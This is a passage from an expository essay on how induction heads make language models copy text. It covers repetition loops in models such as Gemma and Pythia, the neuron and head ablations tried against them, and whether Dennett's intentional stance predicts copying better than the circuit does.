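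An induction head that matches only the current token doesn't account for this failure. If each comma is a separate token, the current token is the prompt's final comma, and the four earlier commas are followed by "B" twice and "A" twice. A head that also matches the token before the comma promotes "B", because "B" follows both earlier instances of "A,". McKenzie and colleagues suggest that small models may have done better only because they were worse at picking up the alternation.

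Resisting Correction, by Joe Cavanagh, Andrew Gritsevskiy and Derik Kauffman, tests whether language models can repeat a sentence exactly. The prompt gives two correctly repeated examples, then a sentence with something unusual in it, such as "larger language models will follow prios over directions". The model has written its copy as far as "follow" and must choose between "prios" and "priors". Small models usually kept the mistake, while larger models corrected it more often. Extra training on human preferences made copying accuracy fall more steeply with model size, although it was meant to make the models more helpful.

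This is a failure to copy, since "prios" came after "Follow" earlier in the text and an induction head should promote it again. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models have a stronger bias toward correct English, which could outweigh copying even if copying also improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model's knowledge of English favors "priors" by 3 logits and copying adds 5 to "prios". The misspelling then ends up 2 logits ahead. If those figures are 8 and 6 in a larger model, the correction ends up 2 logits ahead.

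Nobody appears to have traced either failure to induction heads. McKenzie and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues' work as background for the pattern task, but they compared answers and didn't examine the models' components. The closest evidence comes from Crosbie and Shutova, who found that removing induction heads made Llama-3-8B worse at recognizing alternating letters, but in their task using the pattern helped the model answer correctly. A direct test would block the heads' attention to matching tokens in Korbak's prompts and check whether "A" becomes more likely relative to "B".

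The prize results are also a poor guide to current models because the newest models tested were early versions of GPT-4. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the 11 prize tasks, performance fell as models grew, then recovered in large enough ones. With one worked example in the prompt, all 11 tasks showed either this recovery or a flat trend. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites the prize results as evidence that models can use added capacity for unhelpful shortcuts, but introduces new tasks to study the effects of longer reasoning.

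The circuit correctly predicts that "Tokyo" will become more likely as the capital of China. It doesn't predict the rise of "Promotion", and it wrongly predicts that larger models will keep "prios". If we assume a speaker's goal, we correctly expect "orange" to remain the answer to the mango question, but we are often wrong about larger models on both prize tasks. The predictor's goal could explain a small rise in "Promotion" if words that have appeared once tend to recur, but it gives no reason to expect switching off a few dozen particular heads to remove most of the effect.

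## Loops in generated text

In the earlier cases, the model copied from text it was given. It can also copy from its own output, and sometimes it repeats a single phrase until it reaches its length limit.

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) documents repetition loops in Google's publicly released Gemma 4 models. The smallest model, Gemma 4 E2B, ended in a loop in seven of eight attempts to list the 88 constellations alphabetically. In one, the first 47 names were mostly correct, but every line from 48 to 88 was "Volans". The 31-billion-parameter model looped in five of eight attempts to list the episodes of the television series *The Wire*, but only when it wrote out its reasoning first.

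### How one repeat leads to the next

Suppose a model has written *the rain fell and*, and its next token happens to be "the", which is common enough to recur by chance. This "the" matches the earlier one, so an induction head promotes "rain". If the model writes "rain", that token has a match too, and the head promotes "fell", then "and", then "the". By the third "the", the text contains the four-token phrase twice, so the head can attend to two earlier places where "rain" came next.

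Each copy strengthens the pull. In an example with invented numbers, 40 unrelated tokens come before the loop, and the head's match score is 3 at the right positions and 0 elsewhere. After m full copies, the share of attention on "rain" is

m e³ / (m e³ + 3m + 41),

because each copy adds one matching position and three others. Suppose also that "rain" would have a probability of 2% without the head, and that full attention would add 8 to its logit:

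| Copies so far | Attention on "rain" | Probability of "rain" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 78% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 88% |

Heads that match several tokens in a row would add to the effect, since after one full repeat the preceding tokens match as well.

This account fits loops that repeat a phrase exactly, which Lazaridis and colleagues call tight loops. The constellation list is a soft loop, in which the line numbers keep rising while the name stays the same. Copying can't supply the next number. If each full stop is a separate token, a head that matches only the full stop would also promote all the earlier names, and "Volans" would gain an advantage only after it had appeared on several lines. Something else probably started the loop. The model had skipped about 40 names by the time it reached Volans, and only Vulpecula comes later in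 the alphabet, so it had almost no names left for the remaining lines.

### Why greedy decoding gets stuck

The text a model writes depends on its probabilities and on the decoding method, which is the rule for picking each token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. In the example, "rain" has a probability of 20% after the first copy, but if no other token has a higher probability, greedy decoding picks it every time. The next copy raises the probability further, so the model is even less likely to leave the loop.

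Random sampling picks each token with the probability the model assigns it. If all four tokens in the loop each have a probability of 20%, the model completes another cycle with probability 0.2⁴, or about once in 600 attempts. At 88% each, it completes another cycle about 60% of the time, so it still leaves the loop fairly soon. At 99% each, it completes another cycle 96% of the time and writes about 24 more on average before it leaves.

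Many systems restrict sampling to avoid very unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p set to 0.7, a copied token with a probability of 78% is the only one left, and sampling becomes greedy. Lazaridis and colleagues used Gemma's default value of 0.95, which would remove every alternative once the copied token's probability passed 95%. This may be one reason the loops persisted through most changes to the sampling settings.

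A repetition penalty is a more direct remedy. It lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, including tokens that need to be repeated. A setting of 1.15 reduced some Gemma loops and did not harm the one code-writing task that Lazaridis and colleagues tried. At 1.30, the E4B model ran to the length limit in 22 of 30 attempts at that task, with increasingly broken syntax. After using the real Rust command `writeln!` several times, it switched to an invented one, `writable!`. The penalty also turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". The 31-billion-parameter model didn't have this problem with the code.

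### Repeating on request

The feedback account implies that a model should start repeating a word easily but have trouble stopping. In *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains* (2025), Wang and colleagues report that models ranging from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 kept repeating past the requested number of repetitions. A plausible reason is that the induction circuit finds what followed a word's previous occurrence but doesn't keep count of the copies.

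Wang and colleagues call their explanation induction head toxicity. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their theory that induction heads come to dominate the logits and suppress the contributions of other heads. On this theory, the problem is the balance between heads, and the copying itself may be working normally. Wang and colleagues propose scaling down the induction heads.

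But a model that should keep repeating a single word can drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to attention sinks. Models normally give the first token of a text a very large share of their attention, which helps them write fluently, and a long run of one word disrupts the circuit that produces this pattern. A forecaster who extended the table above to a thousand copies would expect an ever more stable loop and miss this failure.

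### Loops without a repeated prompt

The feedback account explains how a loop continues better than it explains how one starts. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* credits Mahaut and Franzon (2025) with separating two mechanisms. They compared prompts designed to make a model copy with ordinary text from the Pile that happened to lead to a loop. They mainly used Pythia-1.4B and repeated the analysis with Pythia-70M and Pythia-6.9B. Every copying prompt led to repetition, and 98.9% of the ordinary texts did with the 70M model, 82.5% with the 1.4B model and 83.1% with the 6.9B model. Except in the smallest model, the repeated passage was typically about 25 tokens long.

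With copying prompts, Pythia-1.4B relied on a small number of attention heads. Its confidence was low at first and rose around the second cycle. This is expected under the feedback account, because there is nothing to match until there has been one copy. Some heads increasingly worked against the repetition, perhaps like the copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 Small, though their role was unclear. With ordinary prompts, Mahaut and Franzon found no such group of heads. Attention settled on tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks, which they interpret as a fallback for when the model can't retrieve anything relevant.

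They also compared snapshots from training and found that the heads involved in prompted copying specialized gradually and late, while loops after ordinary text appeared very early. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* also reports early repetition. Its small transformers tended to repeat themselves while their loss was stalled, before they suddenly learned the task, and Pythia and OLMo showed the same tendency early in training. During the plateau, the internal vectors for different tokens became nearly parallel, which would make it hard for the model to tell the tokens apart. Loops that appear before a model has induction heads must have another cause. But a finished model could loop for a different reason than an early snapshot does, so the timing alone doesn't show why finished models loop.

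The two kinds of loop also behaved differently under sampling. When the prompt already contained several cycles, loops from copying prompts stayed close to their greedy versions even at high values of p, while loops from ordinary prompts varied more. When p was below 0.5, nearly all outputs still repeated something, but often a different passage.

The separation isn't complete. Pythia-70M used the same two heads in both conditions, and they became much more active at the second cycle. In the larger models, the two kinds of loop grew more alike in later cycles. A loop could therefore begin as a fallback and continue through copying once it had produced something to copy. The study's comparison of heads is less reliable for Pythia-6.9B because the researchers ran that model at reduced numerical precision.

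### Removing heads, neurons and features

If induction heads keep a loop going, removing them when it starts should help end it. Doan and colleagues tested this with 100 texts that had become repetitive under greedy decoding. Removing the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced the repetition, but removing more brought some of it back. Removing random heads also helped somewhat. Any disturbance can change which token is most likely, and under greedy decoding one different token may be enough to end the loop.

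A forum post, *ablating induction heads leads to an increase in local*, reports more repetition after induction heads are removed together. It also reports a slight increase in entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, and does not attribute the combination to a specific mechanism. This is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that repetition is a fallback, which a model may need more when it can no longer retrieve earlier text.

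Repetition neurons provide another target. A neuron here is one unit in a feed-forward block, and it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to how active it is. To find the relevant ones, Doan and colleagues marked where the repetition began in 1,000 texts and computed

Δ = average activity in the next 30 tokens − average activity in the previous 30 tokens

for each neuron. They then switched off neurons with the largest differences in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 458,752 neurons. Besides the loops, they measured how often the model recognized a pattern in letters or word pairs after ten examples, and how well it translated:

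| Removed | Effect on loops | Patterns recognized, change in percentage points | Translation score (BLEU), change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 neurons in middle layers | Fewer | −2 to −7 | −0.8 to +0.2 |
| 250 neurons in late layers | Up to 40% less repetition | −38 to −68 | −12.0 to −3.6 |
| Top 3% of induction heads | Sharp drop | −53 to −77 | Not tested |

The middle-layer neurons therefore offer a much better trade than the induction heads.

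Doan and colleagues propose that the heads detect a repeated pattern and then activate the neurons, which reinforce the pattern. Removing both groups cut pattern recognition by more than 90% in three of five tasks. They interpret the larger loss from removing both as evidence for this sequence, but it could equally mean that the two groups work partly in parallel. If the neurons depended only on the heads' output, removing them along with the heads should cause little further loss.

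The neurons' positions also give the idea only mixed support. *Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) compared where the two groups occur in three models. Both were concentrated in the same two regions in Gemma-2B, but their positions did not match closely in Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Yao, Yang and colleagues looked for learned features instead in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into many patterns, only a few of them active at a time. They located the layers most involved in repetition, then stimulated features there to see which ones produced it. Deactivating those features reduced the repetition. Using both tests is more convincing than deactivating features alone, because many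 kinds of damage can interrupt a loop but fewer interventions should start one.

### When one neuron is enough

Lazaridis and colleagues permanently changed the weights of the Gemma models and tested them on complete answers. In E2B, 13 of 128 answers looped before any change. Removing the three neurons in one layer that contributed most to a captured loop left four loops, each repeating a constellation name. Reversing the sign of a single neuron's output left no loops. Removing a neuron only stops it from raising the probability of the repeated word, while reversing its output makes it lower that probability.

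The success didn't carry over well to new tests. The researchers had chosen the neuron using those same 128 answers. They then tried it with new random seeds, on rewordings of four of the prompts and on two new lists. They also tested larger edits, including one to a model that divides much of its feed-forward computation among small blocks called experts. Each row covers 96 answers:

| Model | Change | Loops before | Loops after |
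|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron reversed | 6 | 4 |
| E2B | One neuron reversed, another strengthened | 6 | 1 |
| E4B | Three neurons removed | 18 | 2 |
| 26B | Three experts switched off | 9 | 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons removed | 13 | 3 |

The one-neuron edit stopped five of the six loops but caused three new ones, and fewer answers came to a natural end. The two-neuron edit also made E2B's lists less complete.

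For comparison, Lazaridis and colleagues applied five random edits of the same size to each model. The chosen edit worked better than all five in E4B with and without written reasoning, in E2B without it, and in the 31-billion-parameter model with it. In the 26-billion-parameter model, it did no better than chance would explain. All the loops in the new tests came from reworded versions of the original prompts, so there is little evidence that the edits would stop loops on other tasks.

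The search also found mostly different neurons for each loop. When the researchers analyzed several loops from the same prompt in E4B, the lists of the 100 most important neurons overlapped by only about 10% on average. In the 31-billion-parameter model, they overlapped by about 20%. The edits can prevent a loop, but they don't identify a single circuit behind all loops. The study didn't test induction heads separately, but attention did support at least one loop. During a captured loop in the 26-billion-parameter model, zeroing one layer's attention output lowered the probability of the repeated token by 0.24.

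Stopping the repetition doesn't give a model the facts it is missing. Given several thousand tokens, the two larger models often stopped repeating a phrase exactly but kept correcting the same episode title without settling on an answer. Lazaridis and colleagues call this doom looping. In Qwen3.5-4B, a model from another family, editing 100 neurons removed detected loops from 111 answers but added them to 34 others, and 54 of those 111 answers still ran to the length limit.

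### Training data or the trained network

Researchers also disagree about where the tendency to loop comes from. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, reviews two explanations and compares 17 models. On one side, Fu and colleagues (2021) blamed words with high inflow, which is the sum of a word's probabilities after every possible preceding word:

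inflow(w) = Σ_v p(w | v).

Generated text can loop because a word that many other words lead to is easy to return to. Li and colleagues (2023) argued for a broader cause, repetition in the training text. They trained GPT-2 on texts sorted by how repetitive they were and found a strong correlation between repetition in the training text and in the output. Blocking attention to repeated words during training reduced this repetition in the output, which is causal evidence for their claim. Other explanations are based on mechanisms inside the trained network, such as copying circuits and repetition features.

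For his comparison, published in September 2026, Vera Zúñiga gave each model two random tokens, took the likeliest next token, and then showed the model only the last two tokens again:

x_{t+1} = argmax_x p(x | x_{t−1}, x_t).

He repeated this from 96 starting pairs and measured φ, the share that ended on a token the model repeated forever. Training data and size alone did not determine φ. Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M are similar in size and were both trained on the Pile, but φ was 0.43 for Pythia-160M and only 0.05 for GPT-Neo-125M. Across model sizes, φ stayed between 0.37 and 0.80 for Pythia and never exceeded 0.05 for GPT-Neo.

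GPT-Neo and Pythia often reached the same token, a line break, but Pythia then kept repeating it while GPT-Neo went on to produce other tokens. Both models are transformers, so the broad type of network doesn't explain the difference. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text may determine which token a model reaches, and that something in the weights may determine whether the model keeps repeating it.

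His test of inflow gave less support to Fu and colleagues. In 12 of 13 models, the most common final token was in the top tenth for inflow, but common words tend to have high inflow anyway. When he compared that token with 50 others of similar frequency, its inflow was higher than typical in only one model. This agrees with Li and colleagues, who had concluded that inflow matters mainly through repetition.

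Vera Zúñiga acknowledges that his comparison can't refute an experiment that changed the training data, because he didn't change any himself. The models also differed in their tokenizers, training schedules and the order of their texts, any of which might explain the gap. Pythia was the only family trained on the Pile that tended to get stuck in loops, though models that did so were common elsewhere in the sample. A version of Pythia trained on text with near-duplicates removed scored almost the same as the original, 0.43 against 0.46, but it read much of that smaller collection twice. The effect of repeated data may also depend on the number of repeats. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, found that a model's loss was worst at an intermediate number, although they weren't studying loops.

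The measure, φ, also comes from conditions far from ordinary writing, because the models see only the last two tokens. When Vera Zúñiga let them see the last 16, φ fell to zero in four of six models. With two tokens in view, an induction head can't find an earlier copy of *the rain fell and*. It could help only at the last step, when both visible tokens are the same, so the comparison barely tests the feedback account.

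The two explanations can both be true. Aoyama and colleagues found that repeated word pairs in training help determine whether induction heads form, so repetitive training text could cause loops by helping these heads form. Li and colleagues' intervention may have worked partly by weakening the heads, much as HAPAX weakened them by removing the reward for copying.

We can correctly predict from the circuit that a loop will become harder to leave as it continues, but we can't predict that models will loop before they have induction heads. If we assume the predictor's goal, we expect a phrase that has occurred ten times to occur again, but we have no reason to expect that reversing one neuron could prevent it. If we assume the speaker's goal, we expect the model to finish its list of constellations or admit that it can't, but it wrote 41 lines of "Volans" instead.

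## Whether an attributed goal predicts copying

In each of the seven cases, a forecaster could have picked a goal for the model and predicted its output from that. One argument against this method is that models continue the random strings whether or not doing so serves any goal that people would think to attribute to a model. According to this argument, a forecaster can predict this copying from the circuit but will miss it by relying on beliefs and desires alone.

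Nobody seems to have published this argument about induction heads in full, but each premise has a source. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads work on random tokens, and Olsson and colleagues stressed that the rule holds whatever the tokens are. The premise about goals comes from Shanahan, who argues that a simple question-answering system built on a language model has no communicative intent, and that even by the relaxed standards of the intentional stance it doesn't know that a person asked the question or will read the answer. The premise that a model's training objective reveals little about how the model meets it comes from Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. A forecaster therefore can't work out the copying circuit just from knowing that training rewards good predictions.

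Shanahan accepts talk of what a model "thinks" as harmless shorthand, as long as everyone understands it that way. Beckmann and Queloz use their premise to argue that models can develop a kind of understanding. None of them draws the argument's conclusion, and whether it follows depends on which goal the forecaster attributes to the model.

### A helpful speaker and a random string

If a user asks for a list to be repeated, the speaker's goal clearly predicts copying. The goal is little help in predicting the response to a random string sent without a request. Dennett warns that predicting behavior from goals and information may fail if they don't single out one best move. Here, the speaker's goal makes an unrelated reply, such as a soup recipe, unlikely, but it doesn't make continuing the string more likely than asking about it.

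The circuit also predicts less about chatbots than the argument assumes. Shanahan describes how hidden text can turn a bare model into a chatbot. His example introduces a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI agent called BOT, then gives two sample questions with answers. The user's message follows, then the label "BOT:", and the model continues from there. If the message is *lamp seven crust Ohio … lamp seven crust*, the model's answer comes right after the label, not after "crust". The label appears twice earlier, before "The answer is 4" and "He was born in Germany", so a head that matches the label would promote "The" and "He". The circuit predicts "Ohio" only if the model starts writing where the string stops.

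The speaker's goal was not a sensible choice for the two-layer models in the original test, because nobody had trained them to converse. Dennett describes how to choose a more suitable goal for something very unlike a person. He imagines a visitor to a planet whose inhabitants have nothing obvious in common with humans. If natural selection shaped them, the visitor can work out what helps and harms them, given how they are built, and attribute beliefs and desires on that basis. The visitor assumes that they are rational, perceive and act, but not that they share any particular human desire.

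Training shapes a model somewhat as natural selection shapes an animal. Beckmann and Queloz report an argument by Mollo and Millière that training is a form of selection and gives a model's internal states their functions. Because training selects for low loss, Dennett's procedure attributes the predictor's goal to the model, at least if the model has had no conversational training. If the speaker's goal doesn't predict copying in such a model, that is therefore only weak evidence against intentional forecasts in general.

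### What an ideal predictor would do

Suppose an ideal predictor considers two explanations for a text. One is that every token is an independent random draw from a vocabulary of 50,000. The other is that the text has started to repeat the passage that began at one particular earlier position. If the text is repeating, the next token is certain to match the earlier passage. If it isn't, the chance of a match is 1 in 50,000. By Bayes' rule, each match multiplies the odds of a repeat by 50,000:

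odds after n matches = prior odds × 50,000^n.

Let the prior odds be one in a million. In *lamp seven crust Ohio violin under maple forty lamp seven crust*, the second "lamp" is the first match. The predictor's expectations then change as follows:

| Matches so far | Odds of a repeat | Token to copy next | Its probability | Loss if it comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | lamp | 0.00002 | 10.8 |
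| 1 | 0.05 | seven | 0.048 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2,500 | crust | 0.9996 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 125 million | Ohio | almost 1 | almost 0 |

An ideal predictor therefore also copies, even though it initially assigns a repeat an extremely low probability. Continuing the string serves the goal of predicting text, which is an ordinary goal to attribute to a language model, so the argument from random strings does not count against attributing that goal.

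The two forecasts agree about "Ohio" but can differ about "seven". A head that matches only the current token finds an equally good match at the second "lamp" and the second "crust". With the invented strengths from the two-layer example, it would give "seven" a probability of 0.98, compared with 0.048 for the ideal predictor. Real heads may fall in between, since Scherlis's team explained more of an induction head's effect when they let the rule match two tokens.

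Measuring a model's probabilities after one match and after two may not tell the forecasts apart, because a forecaster who picks the prior after seeing the result can make either outcome look ideal. If the prior odds were one in a thousand instead of one in a million, for example, the odds after one match would be 50, and the ideal predictor would also give "seven" a probability of 0.98.

### Where the predictor's beliefs come from

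The prior has to come from something other than the result, and the training text is the natural source. Aoyama and colleagues found that when a token recurs within 64 tokens of web text, it is followed by the same token as before about 7% of the time. A predictor based only on this average would give the earlier successor a probability of about 0.07 after one match.

Individual words can differ widely from this average. If a token had probability q of appearing even without a repeat, seeing it match multiplies the odds of a repeat by 1/q. For a token with a 1 in 20 chance of appearing anyway, that is a factor of only 20. Starting from odds of one in a million, it would take five such matches in a row before a repeat became more likely than not. An ideal predictor should therefore need more matches before copying after common words than after rare ones, whereas the simple matching rule treats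 both the same.

In ordinary text, a predictor also has reason to expect a word to return even when the words before it don't match those before its earlier appearance. Suppose a surname appears in one document in 10,000, but about once every 100 words in those documents. Before it has appeared, the chance that any given word is that surname is one in a million. After one appearance, the chance is about one in 100. A small rise in the chance of "Promotion" before the mango question could be a side effect of this tendency of words to recur, even though nobody asked about promotions.

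Researchers often describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which a model behaves as if it weighed several explanations of how the text arose. The short strings of symbols that Edelman and colleagues used are a convenient example, because each string had its own rule about which symbol tends to follow which. Suppose there are k symbols and a predictor starts out considering every division of probability among the possible successors equally likely. If the current symbol has appeared n times with a successor, and that successor was b on m of those occasions, the ideal probability for b is

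p(b) = (m + 1) / (n + k).

Suppose there are three symbols. If the current symbol has occurred once before, followed by b, the estimated probability that b comes next is 2/4, or 0.5. If it has occurred ten times before, always followed by b, the estimate is 11/13, or about 0.85. Edelman and colleagues' models eventually made roughly this kind of prediction.

With a vocabulary of 50,000, however, the same formula gives b a probability of only 0.00004 after one occurrence and 0.0002 after ten. This predictor has the same goal as the one in the table and reasons just as well, but it hardly copies because its assumptions about text don't include the possibility that a passage might repeat. Whether an ideal predictor will continue a random string therefore depends on its beliefs about text as well as its goal.

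Training experiments are also evidence against the claim that copying is independent of goals. When the HAPAX method removed the reward for completing repeated pairs, the model copied far less than usual. Induction heads didn't form in models trained on Aoyama and colleagues' artificial texts when copying was usually wrong. So training produces copying largely because copying lowers the loss.

This doesn't mean that the finished model calculates the odds of a repeat. Dennett gives two answers to why attributing beliefs and goals to something helps predict its behavior. The easy answer for a thermostat is that someone designed it well, and for people it is that evolution made them mostly rational. The hard answer describes the machinery, and in 1981 he thought nobody could yet give it for people. For copying, the easy answer is that training rewards low loss. The hard answer describes the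 previous-token head and the induction head, which can produce nearly ideal predictions on random strings without representing the odds of a repeat.

### "It wants to copy"

An attributed goal adds no predictive power if it is chosen afterwards to match the output. We can say that a model wants to copy when it copies successfully, that it wants to fix spelling when it corrects "prios" to "priors", and that it wants to convey the meaning when it paraphrases a sentence. Dennett gives the similar example of a lectern that stays put because it wants to remain at the center of the civilized world, an attribution that doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict about the lectern.

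If we attribute a wish to copy to the model in advance, we can predict that it will continue new random strings and keep the misspelling "prios". The first prediction was right and the second was often wrong in larger models, so the attribution can be tested. But the matching rule already gives both predictions, and it also predicts where the head will attend.

An agent that wants something usually tries other means when one fails. A person copying out a page will look for a pencil if their pen runs dry. Something similar happened during training when the HAPAX researchers first tried penalizing the prefix-matching score, and the model learned to copy by attending one position too late. Trained models adapt less. When Feucht and colleagues removed the token heads from Llama-2-7B, it could no longer repeat nonsense tokens. GPT-2 Small partly made up for the loss of three copying heads, but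 much of that compensation was just weaker suppression. The persistence that makes "it wants to copy" sound right comes mostly from training, which kept rewarding copying by any route.

Independent evidence for the attributed goal is also hard to find. Smith and colleagues point out that a model in a purely conversational setting has no clear distinction between acting and communicating. A person's actions can contradict what they say they want, but a model that only writes text has no other behavior to check. The copied text then serves as evidence for the same goal that is supposed to explain it.

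Failed forecasts are easy to explain away for the same reason. Dennett observes that when someone acts unexpectedly, we first revise our view of what they know or how much they want each thing, and only later doubt that they are rational. Other evidence limits these revisions, since we can usually find out whether someone heard a warning or speaks English. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, so there is more room to adjust them until they fit the behavior.

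Even a successful fit may not identify one set of beliefs. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who says they left a keycard at home. The person could believe it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket, and there may be no fact about which. Similarly, when a model continues a random string, we can't tell from the string alone whether the model wants to copy, wants to predict well or believes that the user wants the list continued.

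### The interpretationist's defense

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if treating it as a rational agent with those states explains its behavior well. They see no further question about whether the states are really inside. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say that, roughly, a good explanation should be sufficiently simpler than its rivals and predict accurately in a wide enough range of circumstances, including ones that haven't occurred.

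Their example of a failed attribution is saying that an apple wants to reach the ground. Gravity is at least as simple an explanation, and it better predicts what the apple would do in other circumstances. But explaining someone's coffee purchase in terms of cells would be vastly more complicated than saying "she wants coffee and believes that this is the way to get it", without enough gain in accuracy to justify the complication.

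On repeated random strings, the copying mechanism explains a language model's behavior better than an attributed goal does. The rule "find what followed the earlier match and raise its logit" is about as simple as the goal "predict the next token well", and it also predicts the effect of removing a layer or mixing each token's attention key with the previous token's. On text in general, the goal tends to be the more useful explanation. The matching rule makes no prediction for most tokens, and a full account of the mechanism would be enormous, while the goal at least yields a forecast for every token. Random strings are an unusually favorable test for the circuit, so its success there is weak evidence about which explanation is better elsewhere.

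Lederman and Mahowald look for evidence of beliefs and intentions in a task that copying can't solve. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, give them an unrelated, invented name and state true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who belonged to the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The description fits Robespierre. If GPT-4 intended the name to stand for him, a forecaster can predict its answers to more questions about Starlight. An induction head could supply "Starlight" after "Marion" but not a fact about Robespierre that wasn't already in the conversation.

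They use this to challenge the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries or printing presses, which pass on information without having beliefs or desires. They say that much more work is needed to establish how reliably models do this, and that the evidence should move only people who have some confidence in interpretationism. Copying random tokens wouldn't support their challenge, because a photocopier can do it flawlessly and nobody thinks a photocopier has beliefs.

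A good explanation of a system in terms of its parts doesn't by itself show that a goal attributed to the system is false. Dennett considers an objection by Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so clever that they could predict people from physics alone. Dennett replies that they would still miss a real pattern. A stockbroker could order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and the effect on the market would be the same. He adds that understanding an engine likewise requires realizing that different devices could do a spark plug's job.

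Different circuits can also produce the same copying. GPT-2's pointer arithmetic and a single layer with smeared keys both lead to "Ohio", and a list of their parts wouldn't show what they have in common. But "continues a repeated passage" describes the common pattern without mentioning a desire. As with the spark plug, a description of function can leave out the details of the mechanism just as a description of goals can.

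Any beliefs attributed to an induction head would also have very little content. Dennett is willing to attribute a few beliefs to a thermostat, but points out that they are hardly about heat, because with a different sensor and switch the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. It is much harder to reinterpret the states of a system that has many ways of detecting and affecting its surroundings. An induction head is closer to the thermostat, because its rule works the same way whatever the tokens mean, and at most it registers that one token followed another.

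An induction head causes copying, but on one account of desire, it isn't a desire to copy. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses this account while examining attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions by looking for internal states with the right functions. On this account, a desire must have content that the world can satisfy, cause behavior, and dispose the system to act in ways that would satisfy it if the system's beliefs were true. An induction head fails the last condition because it doesn't choose between ways of copying based on anything else the model might believe.

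Friedman and Duede argue that even perfect access to a model's internals may not be enough to determine which attitudes it has, and that researchers need to observe its behavior in many contexts. They illustrate this with the difference between believing a claim and merely accepting it for practical purposes. Someone who only accepts a claim may stop acting on it when more is at stake, while a belief changes mainly with the evidence. A classifier trained to detect truth in the model's internal activity could easily fail to distinguish the two.

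The Inverse Scaling Prize contains a crude test of this kind. In Korbak's task, the prompt said that an alternating pattern would end unexpectedly, yet most models predicted that it would continue. A model that believed the pattern would continue should have revised that belief after reading the prompt. The continuation therefore looks more automatic than reasoned, at least in models up to the early versions of GPT-4. However, nobody traced the behavior to induction heads, and a model might have failed because it didn't understand the instruction.

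Interpretationists can accept such failures. Dennett claims only that intentional forecasts work as well as they do, "which is not perfectly". He says that when a person becomes too unpredictable from the intentional stance, others may switch to a kind of design stance and rely on what they have learned about how that person responds, as an asylum attendant might with a patient who compulsively resists suggestions. A person can also use different stances for different purposes without inconsistency, such as treating a chess computer as a rational opponent during a game and as a set of functional parts when redesigning it.

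So an interpretationist can attribute the predictor's goal to a model in general and explain 41 lines of "Volans" as a design flaw. This is a reasonable defense of the attribution, but it doesn't help predict the loop. To do that, a forecaster would have to switch to the design stance before the loop appears, and would then be forecasting from the model's parts rather than its attributed goal.

### What the predictor's goal leaves open

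Every model trained to predict text can be assigned the same goal, predicting well, so that goal can't be used to predict which models copy better. A standard one-layer transformer can't run the induction circuit, and Arora and colleagues' model with long convolutions was far worse on repeated pairs than a transformer of about the same size.

An intentional forecaster could account for the one-layer model by attributing less information to it. For Dennett, every intentional forecast depends on the information the system has and the constraints it works under. Suppose that, at the second "crust", the model has no information about which word came before "Ohio". Without other clues, its best strategy is to spread its probability evenly over the words in the text. This matches the earlier estimate for a one-layer model that raises all their logits equally. The intentional forecast is now correct,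 but the forecaster had to analyze the attention layer to find out what information the model lacked.

The goal of predicting text well also doesn't determine when a model learns to copy. Copying text that reliably repeats would have lowered the loss from the first training step, yet induction heads formed only after tens of millions to billions of tokens. In Lv and colleagues' models, exact copying of long random strings came even later, after the training loss had leveled off. Batch size and context length help predict when the heads will form, but neither changes what counts as a good prediction.

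Nor does the goal indicate which failures will remain after training. Consider the passage of 1,024 random tokens that Godey and Artzi repeated once. An ideal predictor with prior odds of one in a million would lose 10.8 nats on the first token of the second copy, 3.0 on the next and almost nothing on the rest. Its total loss on the second copy can't exceed

−ln(0.000001) ≈ 13.8 nats,

however long the passage is, because by then it has paid the full price of having doubted the repeat. Godey and Artzi's ordinary model with full attention lost 13.8 nats on average for every token, about a thousand times as much in total. Divided attention may explain part of this, but the circuit doesn't predict a loss that high either.
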